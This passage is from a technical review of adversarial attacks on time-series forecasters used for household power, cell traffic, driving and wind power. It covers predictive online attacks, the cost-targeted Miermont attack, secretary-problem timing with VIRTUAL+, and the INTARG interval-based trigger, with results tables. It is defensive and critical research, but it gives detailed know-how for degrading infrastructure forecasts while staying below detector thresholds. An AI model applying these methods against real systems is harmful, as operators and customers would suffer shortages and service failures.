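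The toy forecaster shows why the second part matters. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the forecasts and gives the second forecast after 18:04 three times the weight of the first or third. Raising the 18:04 reading by 0.1 kW raises the first forecast by 0.15 kW, lowers the second by 0.08 kW and raises the third by 0.03 kW. The weighted total is 0.15 − 0.24 + 0.03 = −0.06, so the attacker should lower the reading, even though an attacker who looked only at the first forecast would raise it.

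Joe and colleagues compared four attacks that differ only in how they handle the future loss.

| Attack | Future inputs used in the calculation |
|---|---|
| Greedy | None, because the attack ignores the future loss |
| IID | Random draws from past inputs, in no particular order |
| Predictive | Samples from a model trained to continue the stream |
| Clairvoyant | The true future inputs |

The predictive attack uses its model of the stream to generate possible continuations, then runs a version of PGD to find the current change and the next *K* changes together, where *K* is fixed. It applies only the current change. When the next input arrives, it discards the other *K* and repeats the process with that input included.

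The attack improved as the plan length *K* grew, until the model of the stream became unreliable. Longer plans then made the attack worse because they were based on predicted inputs that did not arrive.

### What the 98% figure covers

Joe and colleagues state in their summary that the predictive attack reaches 98% of the clairvoyant attack's performance on average. They calculated this figure from the share of time steps at which the network gave the attacker's chosen label, so it applies only to their four classification tasks. These included predicting hospital patients' mortality every hour and identifying people from how they walked. By the same measure, the predictive attack scored 138% of what the greedy attack did, and the IID attack scored 93% of what the predictive attack did.

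The other two tasks were regression, and neither has a published percentage. One network predicted a car's steering angle from camera images, and the other estimated a building's electricity use from weather sensors. In both tasks, the attacker tried to make the output follow a chosen curve. A lower MSE between the output and that curve meant a more successful attack.

On the steering task, with a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the predictive attack had an MSE of 0.35 and the greedy attack 0.41. Looking ahead reduced the MSE from the target by about 15%, a smaller gain than the 38% improvement on the classification tasks. Joe and colleagues plot the results for the building, which is closer to the forecasters discussed here, but do not tabulate them. In the example they show, the predictive attack follows the target curve more closely than the greedy one.

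The attack can work even when the attacker's model of the stream is fairly poor. Joe and colleagues tested this by mixing each predicted input with random values, so that the result was 40% random. The steering MSE rose only from 0.35 to 0.37, still better than the greedy attack. The IID attack also works, although its random draws contain no information about what comes next. Much of the benefit seems to come from accounting for how a change persists in the network's memory, whatever inputs follow it.

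The one exception, which Joe and colleagues do not discuss, was the walking task, where the degraded predictions cut the attack's success rate from 34% to 25%, below the greedy attack's 28%. An attack that uses poor predictions can do worse than one that uses none, so a tester should always run the greedy attack as a check.

The attack also depends heavily on knowing the steering network's parameters. With a budget of 0.06, the white-box attack had an MSE of 0.30 relative to its target. When the attacker knew only the architecture and had to train a surrogate, the MSE rose to 0.47 with the same budget, which was worse than a white-box greedy attack with a smaller budget.

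### One estimate and three queries

Miermont and colleagues published a simpler online attack in June 2026, one that needs no gradient. Their targets predict how much capacity a mobile cell will need in the next time interval. As each new traffic total arrives, the attacker goes through four steps:

1. Estimate the next total with a separate traffic forecaster.
2. Query the target with the current total unchanged, raised by ε and lowered by ε.
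3. Calculate what each of the three forecasts would cost the operator if the estimate were correct.
4. Apply whichever version costs the most.

The attacker changes only the newest value and never revises it, so the perturbed values stay consistent as new data arrive. The estimate supplies what a one-step attack lacks, mainly the direction in which to push the forecast. The estimate can be inaccurate as long as it ranks the three options correctly.

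The cost function, called α-OMC, treats a shortage of capacity as much worse than an excess, because a shortage breaks the operator's service agreements with customers. Let *z* be the forecast capacity minus the true demand, on a scale where the lowest traffic in the training data is 0 and the peak is 1. With the settings in the experiments, the cost is:

- 1 − 0.1*z* if *z* ≤ 0, a shortage
- 1 − 10*z* if 0 < *z* ≤ 0.1, a thin safety margin
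- *z* − 0.1 if *z* > 0.1, an excess

The cost is lowest, at zero, when the forecast is exactly 0.1 above demand. A shortage of 0.02 costs just over 1, ten times as much as an excess of 0.2. In the general formula, α sets the cost of a shortage (here 1), and a second parameter (here 0.1) sets the slopes and the width of the safety margin.

This shape makes the best direction depend on where the clean forecast lies. Suppose the attacker estimates the next demand at 0.40, and raising or lowering the current total moves the forecast by 0.08 in the same direction.

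| Clean forecast | Cost if unchanged | Cost if raised | Cost if lowered | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Lower |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.12 | Raise |

The first forecast is close enough to the estimated demand that the attacker can lower it to reduce the safety margin. The second leaves so much spare capacity that lowering it would save the operator money, so the attacker raises it to increase the waste.

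Miermont and colleagues tested the attack on 25 cells in Milan, with data every ten minutes, and on 30 cells in an hourly dataset from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They trained a separate small convolutional network for each cell to predict one step ahead from the last six totals. The perturbation was 10% of peak traffic.

| | Milan | ITU |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, no attack | 0.13 | 0.13 |
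| Average cost under attack | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Shortages, no attack | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Shortages under attack | 10.5% | 4.4% |

The attack moved the forecasts by similar amounts on the two datasets, an average of 20.8% in Milan and 17.2% in the ITU data. The cost rose more in Milan because more of the clean forecasts there were just above demand, where a small downward push causes a shortage. An attack can therefore raise costs by quite different amounts for two forecasters with the same clean cost and similar sensitivity to their inputs. An operator could find this weakness without an attack by counting how often the forecast slightly exceeds demand.

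### A simulated estimate of future traffic

The figures above come from a simulated estimator that returns the true next value plus noise. Miermont and colleagues set its MSE to 0.025 to match published results for good traffic forecasters. They also simulated a worse estimator, with an MSE of 0.10, and an oracle that knew the next value exactly. The attack did the most harm with the oracle and the least with the worse estimator, though even that did more harm than a perturbation in a random direction. The oracle added only moderately to the harm done with the better estimator. In Milan, it raised the average cost to 3.1 times its clean value, compared with 2.4 times for the better estimator.

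Noise that averages zero may make the attack look more effective than it is, as mentioned earlier, but the size of the noise may make it look less effective. On the scale from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.025 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.16, which is larger than the perturbation itself. A real forecaster working ten minutes ahead might well be more accurate. A tester can settle this by training an estimator on past data and using it in place of the simulated one.

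The harm fades quickly once the attacker stops. It is greatest on the next forecast, still noticeable on the one after, and almost gone by the sixth, when only one altered total remains in the window. This is partly because the attacker chose each change to damage only the next forecast. Miermont and colleagues expect the harm to spread more evenly if the attacker plans for several forecasts at once, but they did not test this. They also did not test long windows. The newest total has a lot of influence when there are six inputs, but a forecaster with 96 inputs might hardly respond to a change in one.

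### Retraining on the altered data

Operators often retrain their forecasters on recent data, so values falsified during an attack may end up in the training set. Miermont and colleagues retrained the Milan forecasters entirely on attacked data and tested them on clean data from later weeks. The table shows how much the retrained forecasters' average cost exceeded that of forecasters trained on clean data.

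| Perturbation, share of peak | Random direction | Noisier estimator | Better estimator | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.00 |
| 10% | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| 20% | +0.25 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The attack that most damaged live forecasts did the least harm when the network was retrained on the altered data. Miermont and colleagues suggest that well-chosen changes form a regular pattern, which a network can learn without losing accuracy on clean data, whereas random changes behave like noise. An attacker who wanted lasting damage might therefore do better with random changes. A forecaster that recovers well from one kind of attack may not recover from another, so operators should keep data from a suspected attack out of the training archive, even if the changes look like ordinary noise.

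### How much time each step allows

The computing times given earlier for Joe and colleagues' building and steering tasks are how long the predictive attack needed at each step to reach 90% of its full strength. Their hospital task left even more spare time.

| Task | New data every | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting patient mortality | 3,600 s | 0.03 s |
| Estimating a building's electricity use | 600 s | 0.05 s |
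| Steering a car | 0.03 s | 0.25 s |

Only the steering attack is too slow to keep up with the incoming data. Joe and colleagues expect dedicated hardware or a smaller model of the stream to speed it up. Miermont and colleagues' attack should be faster still, since it needs only one traffic estimate and three forecasts per step.

When data arrive too fast to choose each change separately, the attacker can choose several at once. Gong and colleagues' sound recordings contained 16,000 values per second, so their network chose the changes for 160 values at a time. The drawback is that the last changes in each batch are based on slightly older information.

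The imitation approach also saves time by replacing a search with one pass through a trained network. Joe and colleagues rebuilt it for their classification tasks, aiming to change only the final label. It achieved 24% to 94% of the clairvoyant attack's success rate, depending on the task, while their slower predictive attack achieved 88% to 100%.

### Preparing part of the attack in advance

*ROOM*, the study of image attacks under a time limit, divides the work into an offline and an online phase. Offline, the attacker computes perturbations for a set of sample images and finds the perturbation that correlates most strongly with the others. Online, PGD starts from that perturbation for each new image, so it has less distance to cover than if it started from the clean image or a random point.

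Starting from the prepared pattern helps a lot when there is time for only a few steps, but the benefit disappears with more steps. After ten PGD steps on images of handwritten digits, the classifier correctly identified 84.9% if the attack had started from the clean image, 47% if it had started from a random point, and 13.7% if it had started from the prepared pattern. After 40 steps, all three figures were below 2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the prepared attack reached a 60% success rate while processing 200 images per second, compared with 1.4 per second for ordinary PGD at that success rate.

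Such savings hardly matter for a forecaster that receives data every minute, because ordinary PGD has time for thousands of iterations. When data arrive faster, an attacker could adapt the idea to a stream by reusing the previous plan. The predictive attack calculates changes for the next *K* time steps and keeps only the first, but the rest would probably make a good starting point for the next calculation.

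### A fixed pattern for every input

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every input, with no further calculation. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that one barely visible pattern could make an image classifier mislabel most natural images, and that the same pattern often worked on other networks.

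For a linear one-step forecaster, the best upward perturbation is the same for every window, so a universal pattern would work as well as one computed for each window if the windows were independent. But windows on a stream overlap, so the attacker cannot place the same pattern in every one. For the toy forecaster, the pattern is +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, and repeating it one minute later produces the conflict in the two-window example.

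The attacker can add one continuous signal to the stream, so that each window takes in a different stretch of it. For the toy forecaster, as before, a constant increase of 0.1 kW raises every forecast by 0.10 kW, while a signal that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 kW alternately raises and lowers the forecasts by 0.26 kW. If the clean errors average zero and are unrelated to the signal, the constant increase adds 0.010 to the MSE and the alternating signal adds 0.068, nearly seven times as much. The attacker doesn't need to know any future data to add the alternating signal.

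DeSmet, Girard and colleagues (2023) designed a signal of this type for classifiers in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*. The attack has to work wherever in the signal an input begins, so they stored the signal as a set of waves, shifted it by a random amount of time before adding it to each training example, and then adjusted the waves to increase the classifier's error. They also favoured frequencies already present in the data, so that a filter cannot easily remove the signal. They tested the attack on speech recognition and on the stray radio emissions of electronic devices, but not on forecasters.

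An attacker using a fixed signal doesn't have to compute it during the attack but still needs time to deliver it. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes an earlier attack on automated traders that used a universal perturbation to choose which orders to place. The orders were meant to alter the order book, the list of current offers to buy and sell that the trading model takes as input. In heavily traded shares, the book could change completely before the attacker finished placing the orders, so the attack was limited to lightly traded shares.

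## Deciding which time steps to attack

An attacker on a live stream may have good reason to alter only a few readings. Each false value gives a detector another chance to flag the attack, and a detector that stores past inputs may then block later attempts too. Suppose the attacker will act at only *k* of *n* time steps, for example 6 of the 60 minutes after 18:00, an attack rate of 10%. They must decide whether to attack each step as it arrives, without knowing whether better chances will follow, and they cannot return to a step they skipped.

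### The secretary problem

When *k* is 1, this is the secretary problem. An employer interviews *n* applicants in random order, can compare each with those already seen, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The best strategy for choosing the top applicant is to reject roughly the first 37% (1/e) and then accept the first one who is better than everyone before. When *n* is large, this succeeds about 37% of the time.

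In the *k*-choice version, the employer hires *k* people and tries to maximize their total value. Researchers judge a strategy by its competitive ratio, the share of the best possible total that it is guaranteed to collect on average over all orders of arrival. Albers and Ladewig (2020), in *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem*, credit Robert Kleinberg with introducing this version in 2005, along with an algorithm whose ratio is 1 − 5/√*k*. The ratio is 95% when *k* is 10,000, but the algorithm guarantees nothing when *k* is 25 or less, so an attacker limited to a few time steps needs a different one.

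### VIRTUAL+ on a stream of ten steps

Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, treat each input as an applicant whose value is the model's loss if the attacker alters that input. Their algorithm, VIRTUAL+, works as follows:

1. Let the first *t* steps pass without attacking, but score each one.
2. Keep a reference list of the *k* highest scores so far.
3. Compare each later score with the lowest one on the list. If the new score is at least as high, attack, and put it on the list in place of the lowest.
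4. Stop after *k* attacks.

The printed pseudocode allows an attack whenever at most *k* attacks have already been made, which would permit one too many. The proof uses "fewer than *k*".

In the example below, *k* is 2, the waiting period is four steps, and each score is the error in kW that an attack would add.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
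| Score | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Lowest score on the list | | | | | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 | | |
| Action | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait | Skip | **Attack** | Skip | **Attack** | Done | Done |

The two attacks add 0.63 kW. The best possible pair, steps 8 and 10, would have added 0.70 kW, but the attacker had already used both attacks by step 10. An older algorithm, VIRTUAL, attacks only when the new score replaces a score on its list that came from the waiting period. At step 8 the new score replaces 0.26, which arrived at step 6, after the waiting period, so VIRTUAL would update its list without attacking and miss the best step of the ten.

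VIRTUAL+ does well with this order by chance. Over all orders of the same ten scores, it would add 0.46 kW on average, hardly more than the 0.42 kW from attacking two steps picked at random. One reason is that it makes fewer than two attacks in 46% of orders, because high scores during the waiting period set a threshold that too few later steps reach. Mladenovic and colleagues assume in their experiments that the algorithm always makes all *k* attacks, which requires an extra rule, such as attacking the final steps regardless of score.

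Careful selection helps more when a few steps matter far more than the rest. If two of the ten steps held all the value, VIRTUAL+ would capture about 48% of it on average, compared with 20% for random selection.

### What the guarantee covers

For *k* = 2 and a long stream, the competitive ratio of VIRTUAL+ is at least:

α(3(1 − α) + 2α ln α)

Here α is the share of the stream spent waiting. A longer wait makes the reference list more reliable but misses more of the best steps. The formula peaks at α = 0.3824, where the ratio is 0.427. The ratio rises to 0.457 for *k* = 3 and 0.477 for *k* = 4, compared with 0.368 for VIRTUAL. For *k* between 5 and 100, the SINGLE-REF algorithm has a better guarantee. It compares every step with one fixed score from the waiting period.

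The guarantee assumes that the attacker sees each step's true value when it arrives. An attacker without access to the target sees only a surrogate's loss, which may rank the steps differently. Mladenovic and colleagues call this the stochastic *k*-secretary problem. They assume that a step among the *k* most valuable for the target has a probability of at least γ of also being among the surrogate's top *k*. If *C* is the ratio with true values, the ratio with estimates, *C*ₛ, then satisfies:

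γ*C* ≤ *C*ₛ ≤ *C*

In two of their settings, with 10,000 handwritten digits and *k* = 1,000, about 230 and 324 of the target's top 1,000 images were also in the surrogate's top 1,000, compared with 100 expected by chance. A γ of about 0.2 to 0.3 makes the guarantee weak, although an attacker can do much better than it.

An attacker faces this noisy version of the problem even with white-box access to the forecaster. The loss depends on the true future value, so the attacker can't use the parameters alone to calculate how much an attack at a given time step would increase the loss.

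### Results on image classifiers

Mladenovic and colleagues tested their algorithm only on image classifiers, apart from a simulation on streams of 100 made-up values with added noise. They shuffled each test set into a random stream, computed every attack on a surrogate model, and submitted the selected images to a different model, the target. The table shows how many of 1,000 selected images the target misclassified.

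| Images and attack | Random selection | VIRTUAL+ | Best selection in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 59.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 68.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 65.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 73.8% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| MNIST digits, FGSM | 45.7% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| MNIST digits, PGD | 67.9% | 49.7% | 49.6% |

PGD did better than FGSM on randomly selected images, but FGSM did better when VIRTUAL+ selected them. Mladenovic and colleagues found that many PGD attacks with a high loss on the surrogate failed on the target, so the loss was a poor basis for choosing images. A weaker attack can therefore do more damage if its score better predicts which attacks will succeed.

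This does not explain the last row, where even the hindsight selection, which is meant to rank images by the target's own loss, did worse than random. The random figure in that row has a margin of ±18 points, so the comparison may not mean much.

Selection made the largest difference against classifiers trained on attacked images to make them more robust. On MNIST, FGSM fooled such a classifier on 2.1% of randomly chosen images but on 68.2% of the ten that VIRTUAL+ selected. A tester who reports only the average harm over all time steps could miss a similar weakness in a forecaster.

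These success rates probably overstate how well the algorithm would work against forecasters. On CIFAR-10 with FGSM, the images VIRTUAL+ selected had only 55.5% of the total loss of the best 1,000, compared with 28.7% for random selection. This shortfall hardly matters against a classifier, since an image with a moderate loss may be misclassified just as surely as one with a high loss. A forecaster has no such threshold between right and wrong outputs, so the 55.5% is more relevant than the success rates.

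### Streams that arrive in time order

The secretary framework assumes that items arrive in uniformly random order, as Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues note in *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems*. Unlike shuffled images, household readings violate this assumption because demand follows a daily pattern and readings from neighbouring minutes are similar.

If the ten scores in the example arrived in rising order, as they might before an evening peak, VIRTUAL+ would attack at steps 5 and 6 and add 0.38 kW, less than random choice adds on average. It would never attack if the scores arrived in falling order. An attacker who has seen earlier days can avoid both problems by setting the threshold from past scores at the same hour and skipping the waiting period.

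The threshold can also depend on how many attacks remain. *Learning to Attack* (2026) does this against bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward. Its score combines the chance of success, the expected impact and the difficulty of detection. The score gives more weight to impact when the attacker has many attacks left for the time remaining, and more weight to difficulty of detection when few are left.

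Because a false reading stays in the look-back window, an attack at 18:04 changes the value of attacking at 18:05. VIRTUAL+ gives each step a fixed value, so it cannot account for this.

### Positions within a window

Some selection methods for forecasters choose which readings to alter within a window, rather than when to attack. *Small perturbations are enough* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, Adversarial Attack with Importance Measuring (AAIM). As Su and colleagues describe it, AAIM first uses FGSM, with absolute error as the loss, to compute a change for every time step in the window. It then masks time steps to measure their importance, keeps the changes at the most important ones and restores the original values elsewhere. Wu and colleagues report that AAIM needs much smaller perturbations than earlier attacks.

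The four-input forecaster has weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, starting with the latest reading. If the readings are 0.50, 0.45, 0.42 and 0.40, masking each one in turn by setting it to zero changes the forecast by 0.30, 0.135, 0.042 and 0.04. An attacker who alters only the two most important readings by 0.05 each can shift the forecast by 0.045, compared with 0.055 if they alter all four.

This kind of masking measures the effect of removing a reading, but the attacker needs to know the effect of changing it within the budget. If the latest reading were 0.02, masking it would move the forecast by only 0.012, and AAIM would rank it last. Yet changing it by 0.05 would move the forecast by 0.03, more than changing any other reading. The two rankings agree on a linear model if the budget is a fixed percentage of each reading.

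To avoid searching long windows, Zhang and colleagues alter the most recent readings by default, since these tend to have the most effect. For wind power, Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026) modify MI-FGSM to limit the number of inputs it alters. On a live stream, however, the attacker can alter only the newest reading, so the only choice is whether to attack at that step.

### Selecting windows and predicting the direction

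In *A Gradient-Based Wind Power Forecasting Attack Method Considering Point and Direction Selection*, Jiao, Han and colleagues (2024) train two support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. They use one to decide whether to attack a given window and the other to predict whether FGSM should push the forecast up or down.

An attacker can train the direction classifier on recorded data, where the true values show which direction would have done more harm. Neither classifier needs a waiting period or data that arrives in random order. But the number of attacks depends on how many windows the selection classifier flags, so an attacker with a strict limit on attacks would still need a rule for spreading them out.

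Jiao and colleagues' attack raised the mean absolute percentage error by about 9% on average compared with existing gradient attacks, across two public wind datasets and nine types of forecaster. That figure combines the effects of both classifiers, so it does not isolate the effect of selecting time steps.

Su and colleagues later retested the direction method on road traffic data with a 96-step horizon. When each window could have its own false values, it raised TimesNet's MSE by 105%, more than any other attack they tried. When conflicting values were resolved by random choice, it lost nearly all its effect. Averaged over four forecasters, it changed the MSE by −0.1%, while FGSM raised it by 3.1%. A possible reason is that every change in a window flips sign when the predicted direction is reversed, so neighbouring windows with opposite predictions conflict at most of the readings they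 share. The retest does not cover the choice of windows, but it suggests that judging any selection method on windows treated separately can mislead.

### Extra error as the score

Mladenovic and colleagues score an input by its total loss after the attack, and they count any misclassified image as a success, even one that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. For a forecaster, this would credit the attacker with errors that the model makes on its own. A better score is the extra error, the difference that the attack makes:

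Δₜ = ℒ( *f*(*x*ₜ + δₜ), *y*ₜ₊₁ ) − ℒ( *f*(*x*ₜ), *y*ₜ₊₁ )

Here *x*ₜ is the window at step *t*, δₜ is the perturbation and *y*ₜ₊₁ is the next true value. If the attack moves the forecast closer to the truth, Δₜ is negative.

Suppose an attack can shift the forecast by *s* = 0.3 kW at either of two steps. The clean error *e* would be 0.9 kW at step A and 0.1 kW at step B. With the right direction, the total error after the attack is 1.2 kW at A and 0.4 kW at B, so A looks three times as good a target. The extra error gives a different picture:

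| Error measure | Direction | Extra error | Step A | Step B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Right | *s* | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Absolute | Coin toss | *s* − *e*, or 0 if *e* is larger | 0 | 0.20 |
| Squared | Right | *s*² + 2*es* | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Squared | Coin toss | *s*² | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The best time to attack therefore depends on what the attacker knows and which error they want to raise. An attacker who knows which way to push the forecast and wants to raise the RMSE should act when the forecaster is about to make a large error, whereas one who has to guess the direction and wants to raise the MAE should act when the forecast is about to be accurate. If the clean error has size *e*, the attack shifts the forecast by *s*, and the attacker picks the right direction with probability *p*, the expected extra squared error is *s*² + 2(2*p* − 1)*es*. An attacker who guesses even slightly better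 than chance therefore adds more squared error, on average, at steps with large clean errors.

An attacker with the model's parameters can calculate *s* before acting, but *e* depends on the next value, which isn't known yet. The attacker could estimate *e* using another model's forecast of that value, and INTARG's trigger uses the width of the prediction interval as a rough guide to *e*. If a false reading stays in the stream, the attacker also has to add up Δ over every forecast the reading affects, including any it improves.

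Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues compute INTARG's RMSE only over the attacked steps, so a trigger that picked hard-to-predict steps would raise that figure even with no perturbation.

A tester with recorded data knows every *y* and can calculate Δ for each step. The tester can then compare the total Δ for the steps that a trigger selects with the total for the same number of random steps and with the best total possible in hindsight. For the ten-step stream, the trigger's total is 0.63 kW, compared with 0.42 kW for random steps and 0.70 kW for the best steps.

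## INTARG: timing the attack by the model's prediction intervals

An attacker who will act at only a few time steps must choose them before the true values arrive. INTARG chooses them by the width of the forecaster's prediction interval. At each step, the attacker alters the input only if the interval is unusually wide compared with recent ones. The other components are standard: a small neural forecaster, a published method for computing the intervals, and the gradient attacks described earlier. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues conclude that the timing of an attack can matter as much as the method. However, their experiments lack a control run needed to rule out the possibility that the reported gain comes entirely from picking steps that are hard to forecast anyway.

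### A forecaster trained on a few days of data

The forecasting system first fills its bounded buffer with recent data. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues delete every row with a missing value and rescale each measurement to run from 0 to 1 over this initial buffer. They then use 75% of the buffer to train the forecaster and the other 25% to calibrate the intervals.

Both preparation steps affect how to read the results. A budget of 0.05 allows a change of about 0.3 kW if the initial buffer includes an evening peak of 6 kW, but only 0.1 kW if the family was away and the draw never passed 2 kW. Deleting rows makes readings that were minutes or hours apart look consecutive. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Individual Household Electric Power Consumption* page, nearly 1.25% of the household dataset's rows lack measurements, which is about 26,000 minutes.

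The forecaster is a one-dimensional CNN that predicts the next minute from a short window. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe no retraining during the stream, so the forecasts and intervals still depend on what the models learned from the initial buffer.

### Conformalized quantile regression

The intervals come from a method that Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, built from two older ones. The first, quantile regression, estimates a value that the next reading will stay below with a chosen probability τ. A model learns this estimate *q* by minimising the pinball loss:

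- τ(*y* − *q*) if the true value *y* is above *q*
- (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) otherwise

With τ = 0.9, an estimate 0.1 kW too low has a loss of 0.09, and one 0.1 kW too high has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore raises the estimate until about 90% of readings fall below it. A second estimate with τ = 0.1 gives the lower end of an interval that should contain the next reading 80% of the time. If the interval may miss with probability α, the two estimates use τ = α/2 and τ = 1 − α/2.

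Neural networks often get these estimates wrong, and Romano and colleagues found that the resulting intervals can contain the truth much less often than intended. The second method, conformal prediction, corrects this with the calibration data, which the model did not see in training. Each calibration reading gets a score:

*E* = max(*q*_lo − *y*, *y* − *q*_hi)

The score is the distance by which the reading falls outside the interval. It is negative if the reading is inside. For an interval from 0.8 to 1.4 kW:

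| True value (kW) | *q*_lo − *y* | *y* − *q*_hi | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 1.32 | −0.52 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 1.46 | −0.66 | +0.06 | +0.06 |

The correction *Q* is the (1 − α)(1 + 1/*n*) quantile of the *n* scores, and the final interval runs from *q*_lo − *Q* to *q*_hi + *Q*. Suppose nine calibration readings have scores of −0.30, −0.22, −0.15, −0.12, −0.08, −0.05, −0.02, 0.06 and 0.20. With α = 0.2, the quantile level is 0.8 × 10/9 = 0.889, which corresponds to the eighth-smallest score, so *Q* is 0.06. The example interval widens to 0.74–1.46 kW. The original intervals contained seven of the nine readings, and the corrected ones contain eight. If the original intervals had been too wide, *Q* would have been negative and the correction would have narrowed them.

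Romano and colleagues prove that the corrected interval contains a new value with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the quantile estimates are. The proof requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Household readings are not exchangeable because they follow a daily pattern, so the guarantee does not strictly hold on a live stream.

Computing *Q* only once makes this worse. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 interval methods on seven engineering datasets, aiming for 95% coverage. When the test data resembled the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test points on every dataset. Under the most severe shifts, which included the change from autumn to winter in air-quality sensor data, average coverage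 fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval. Intervals calibrated on a week in August could therefore fall far short of their intended coverage by December.

### The trigger on ten widths

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues use α both for the probability that the interval misses and for the attack rate. These are separate settings, so the attack rate is ρ here. At each step *t*, the attacker computes the width *W*ₜ of the current interval and keeps a history of the last *M* widths. The threshold *T*ₜ is the (1 − ρ) quantile of that history, and the attacker acts if:

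*W*ₜ ≥ *T*ₜ

Suppose *M* is 10, ρ is 10%, and the last ten widths, oldest first, are 0.42, 0.38, 0.55, 0.47, 0.61, 0.40, 0.90, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.73 kW. The 90% quantile of ten values is the ninth smallest, here 0.73 kW. The table shows the next four steps. After each step, the new width replaces the oldest one in the history.

| Time | Width (kW) | Threshold (kW) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:11 | 0.58 | 0.73 | Skip |
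| 18:12 | 0.81 | 0.73 | **Attack** |
| 18:13 | 0.77 | 0.81 | Skip |
| 18:14 | 0.84 | 0.81 | **Attack** |

A width of 0.77 would have triggered an attack at 18:11 but not at 18:13, because the wide interval at 18:12 raised the threshold. Unlike VIRTUAL+, this trigger doesn't need the stream to be in random order, and it never runs out of attacks. But it controls the attack rate only over the long run. If widths rise steadily before an evening peak, each new width exceeds all those in the history, and the attacker attacks at every step until the rise slows. An attacker with a strict limit would have to count attacks separately.

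The choice of *M* also affects which steps are attacked, but Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not report the value they used. With an hour of history, the attacker picks steps that look uncertain compared with the last hour, even at three in the morning, while a week of history would probably put most attacks at the busiest times of day.

### Calibration has no effect on the timing

The width of the corrected interval is:

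*W*ₜ = *q*_hi − *q*_lo + 2*Q*

Since *Q* is a constant computed from the initial buffer, the correction adds the same amount to every width and therefore to the threshold. With *Q* = 0.06, the width at 18:12 rises from 0.81 to 0.93 and the threshold from 0.73 to 0.85. The attacker therefore acts at the same steps with or without calibration. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues write that calibration makes the width a more reliable signal over time, but this could be true only if the system recomputed *Q* during the stream. Without that, the attacker could skip calibration and train on the whole buffer without timing the attack any worse.

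For the same reason, the trigger can still work when coverage is poor, since it only needs to rank the interval widths correctly. Lawal and colleagues found that under severe shift, ensembles of models still ranked their errors correctly even though their intervals were too narrow, a failure INTARG could tolerate. Tree-based methods failed in a way that would harm INTARG more, because their intervals stopped changing once the inputs left the range of the training data.

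This kind of trigger needs intervals that vary in width. Ordinary conformal prediction adds the same margin to every forecast, so every *W*ₜ would equal *T*ₜ and the attacker would act at every step. In a simulated example by Romano and colleagues, the ordinary conformal intervals all had a length of 2.91, while the conformalized quantile intervals varied and averaged 1.99.

### Data and results

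Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues tested INTARG on the UCI household dataset, which covers one house near Paris from December 2006 to November 2010, and on Pecan Street data from 25 homes around Austin, Texas. Each Austin home has about 500,000 rows, one per minute for nearly a year, with 79 measurements per row. The Pecan Street results are averages over the 25 homes.

When the trigger fires, the attacker applies FGSM, BIM or NI-FGSM with a budget of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. The baseline uses the same three attacks at about the same attack rate but ignores the intervals. The RMSE for both covers only the attacked steps. The F1 score measures how well a detector separates attacked inputs from clean ones. It combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a lower score means the attack is harder to detect.

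**UCI household**

| Attack | ε | RMSE, INTARG | RMSE, baseline | Ratio | F1, INTARG | F1, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.05 | 0.253 | 0.117 | 2.16 | 0.165 | 0.369 |
| FGSM | 0.10 | 0.288 | 0.174 | 1.66 | 0.215 | 0.338 |
| FGSM | 0.15 | 0.297 | 0.237 | 1.25 | 0.172 | 0.274 |
| BIM | 0.05 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 2.17 | 0.248 | 0.434 |
| BIM | 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.203 | 1.42 | 0.217 | 0.407 |
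| BIM | 0.15 | 0.310 | 0.287 | 1.08 | 0.209 | 0.556 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.05 | 0.295 | 0.262 | 1.13 | 0.018 | 0.581 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.10 | 0.353 | 0.306 | 1.15 | 0.036 | 0.591 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.15 | 0.393 | 0.348 | 1.13 | 0.101 | 0.596 |

**Pecan Street, average of 25 homes**

| Attack | ε | RMSE, INTARG | RMSE, baseline | Ratio | F1, INTARG | F1, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.05 | 0.230 | 0.098 | 2.35 | 0.226 | 0.279 |
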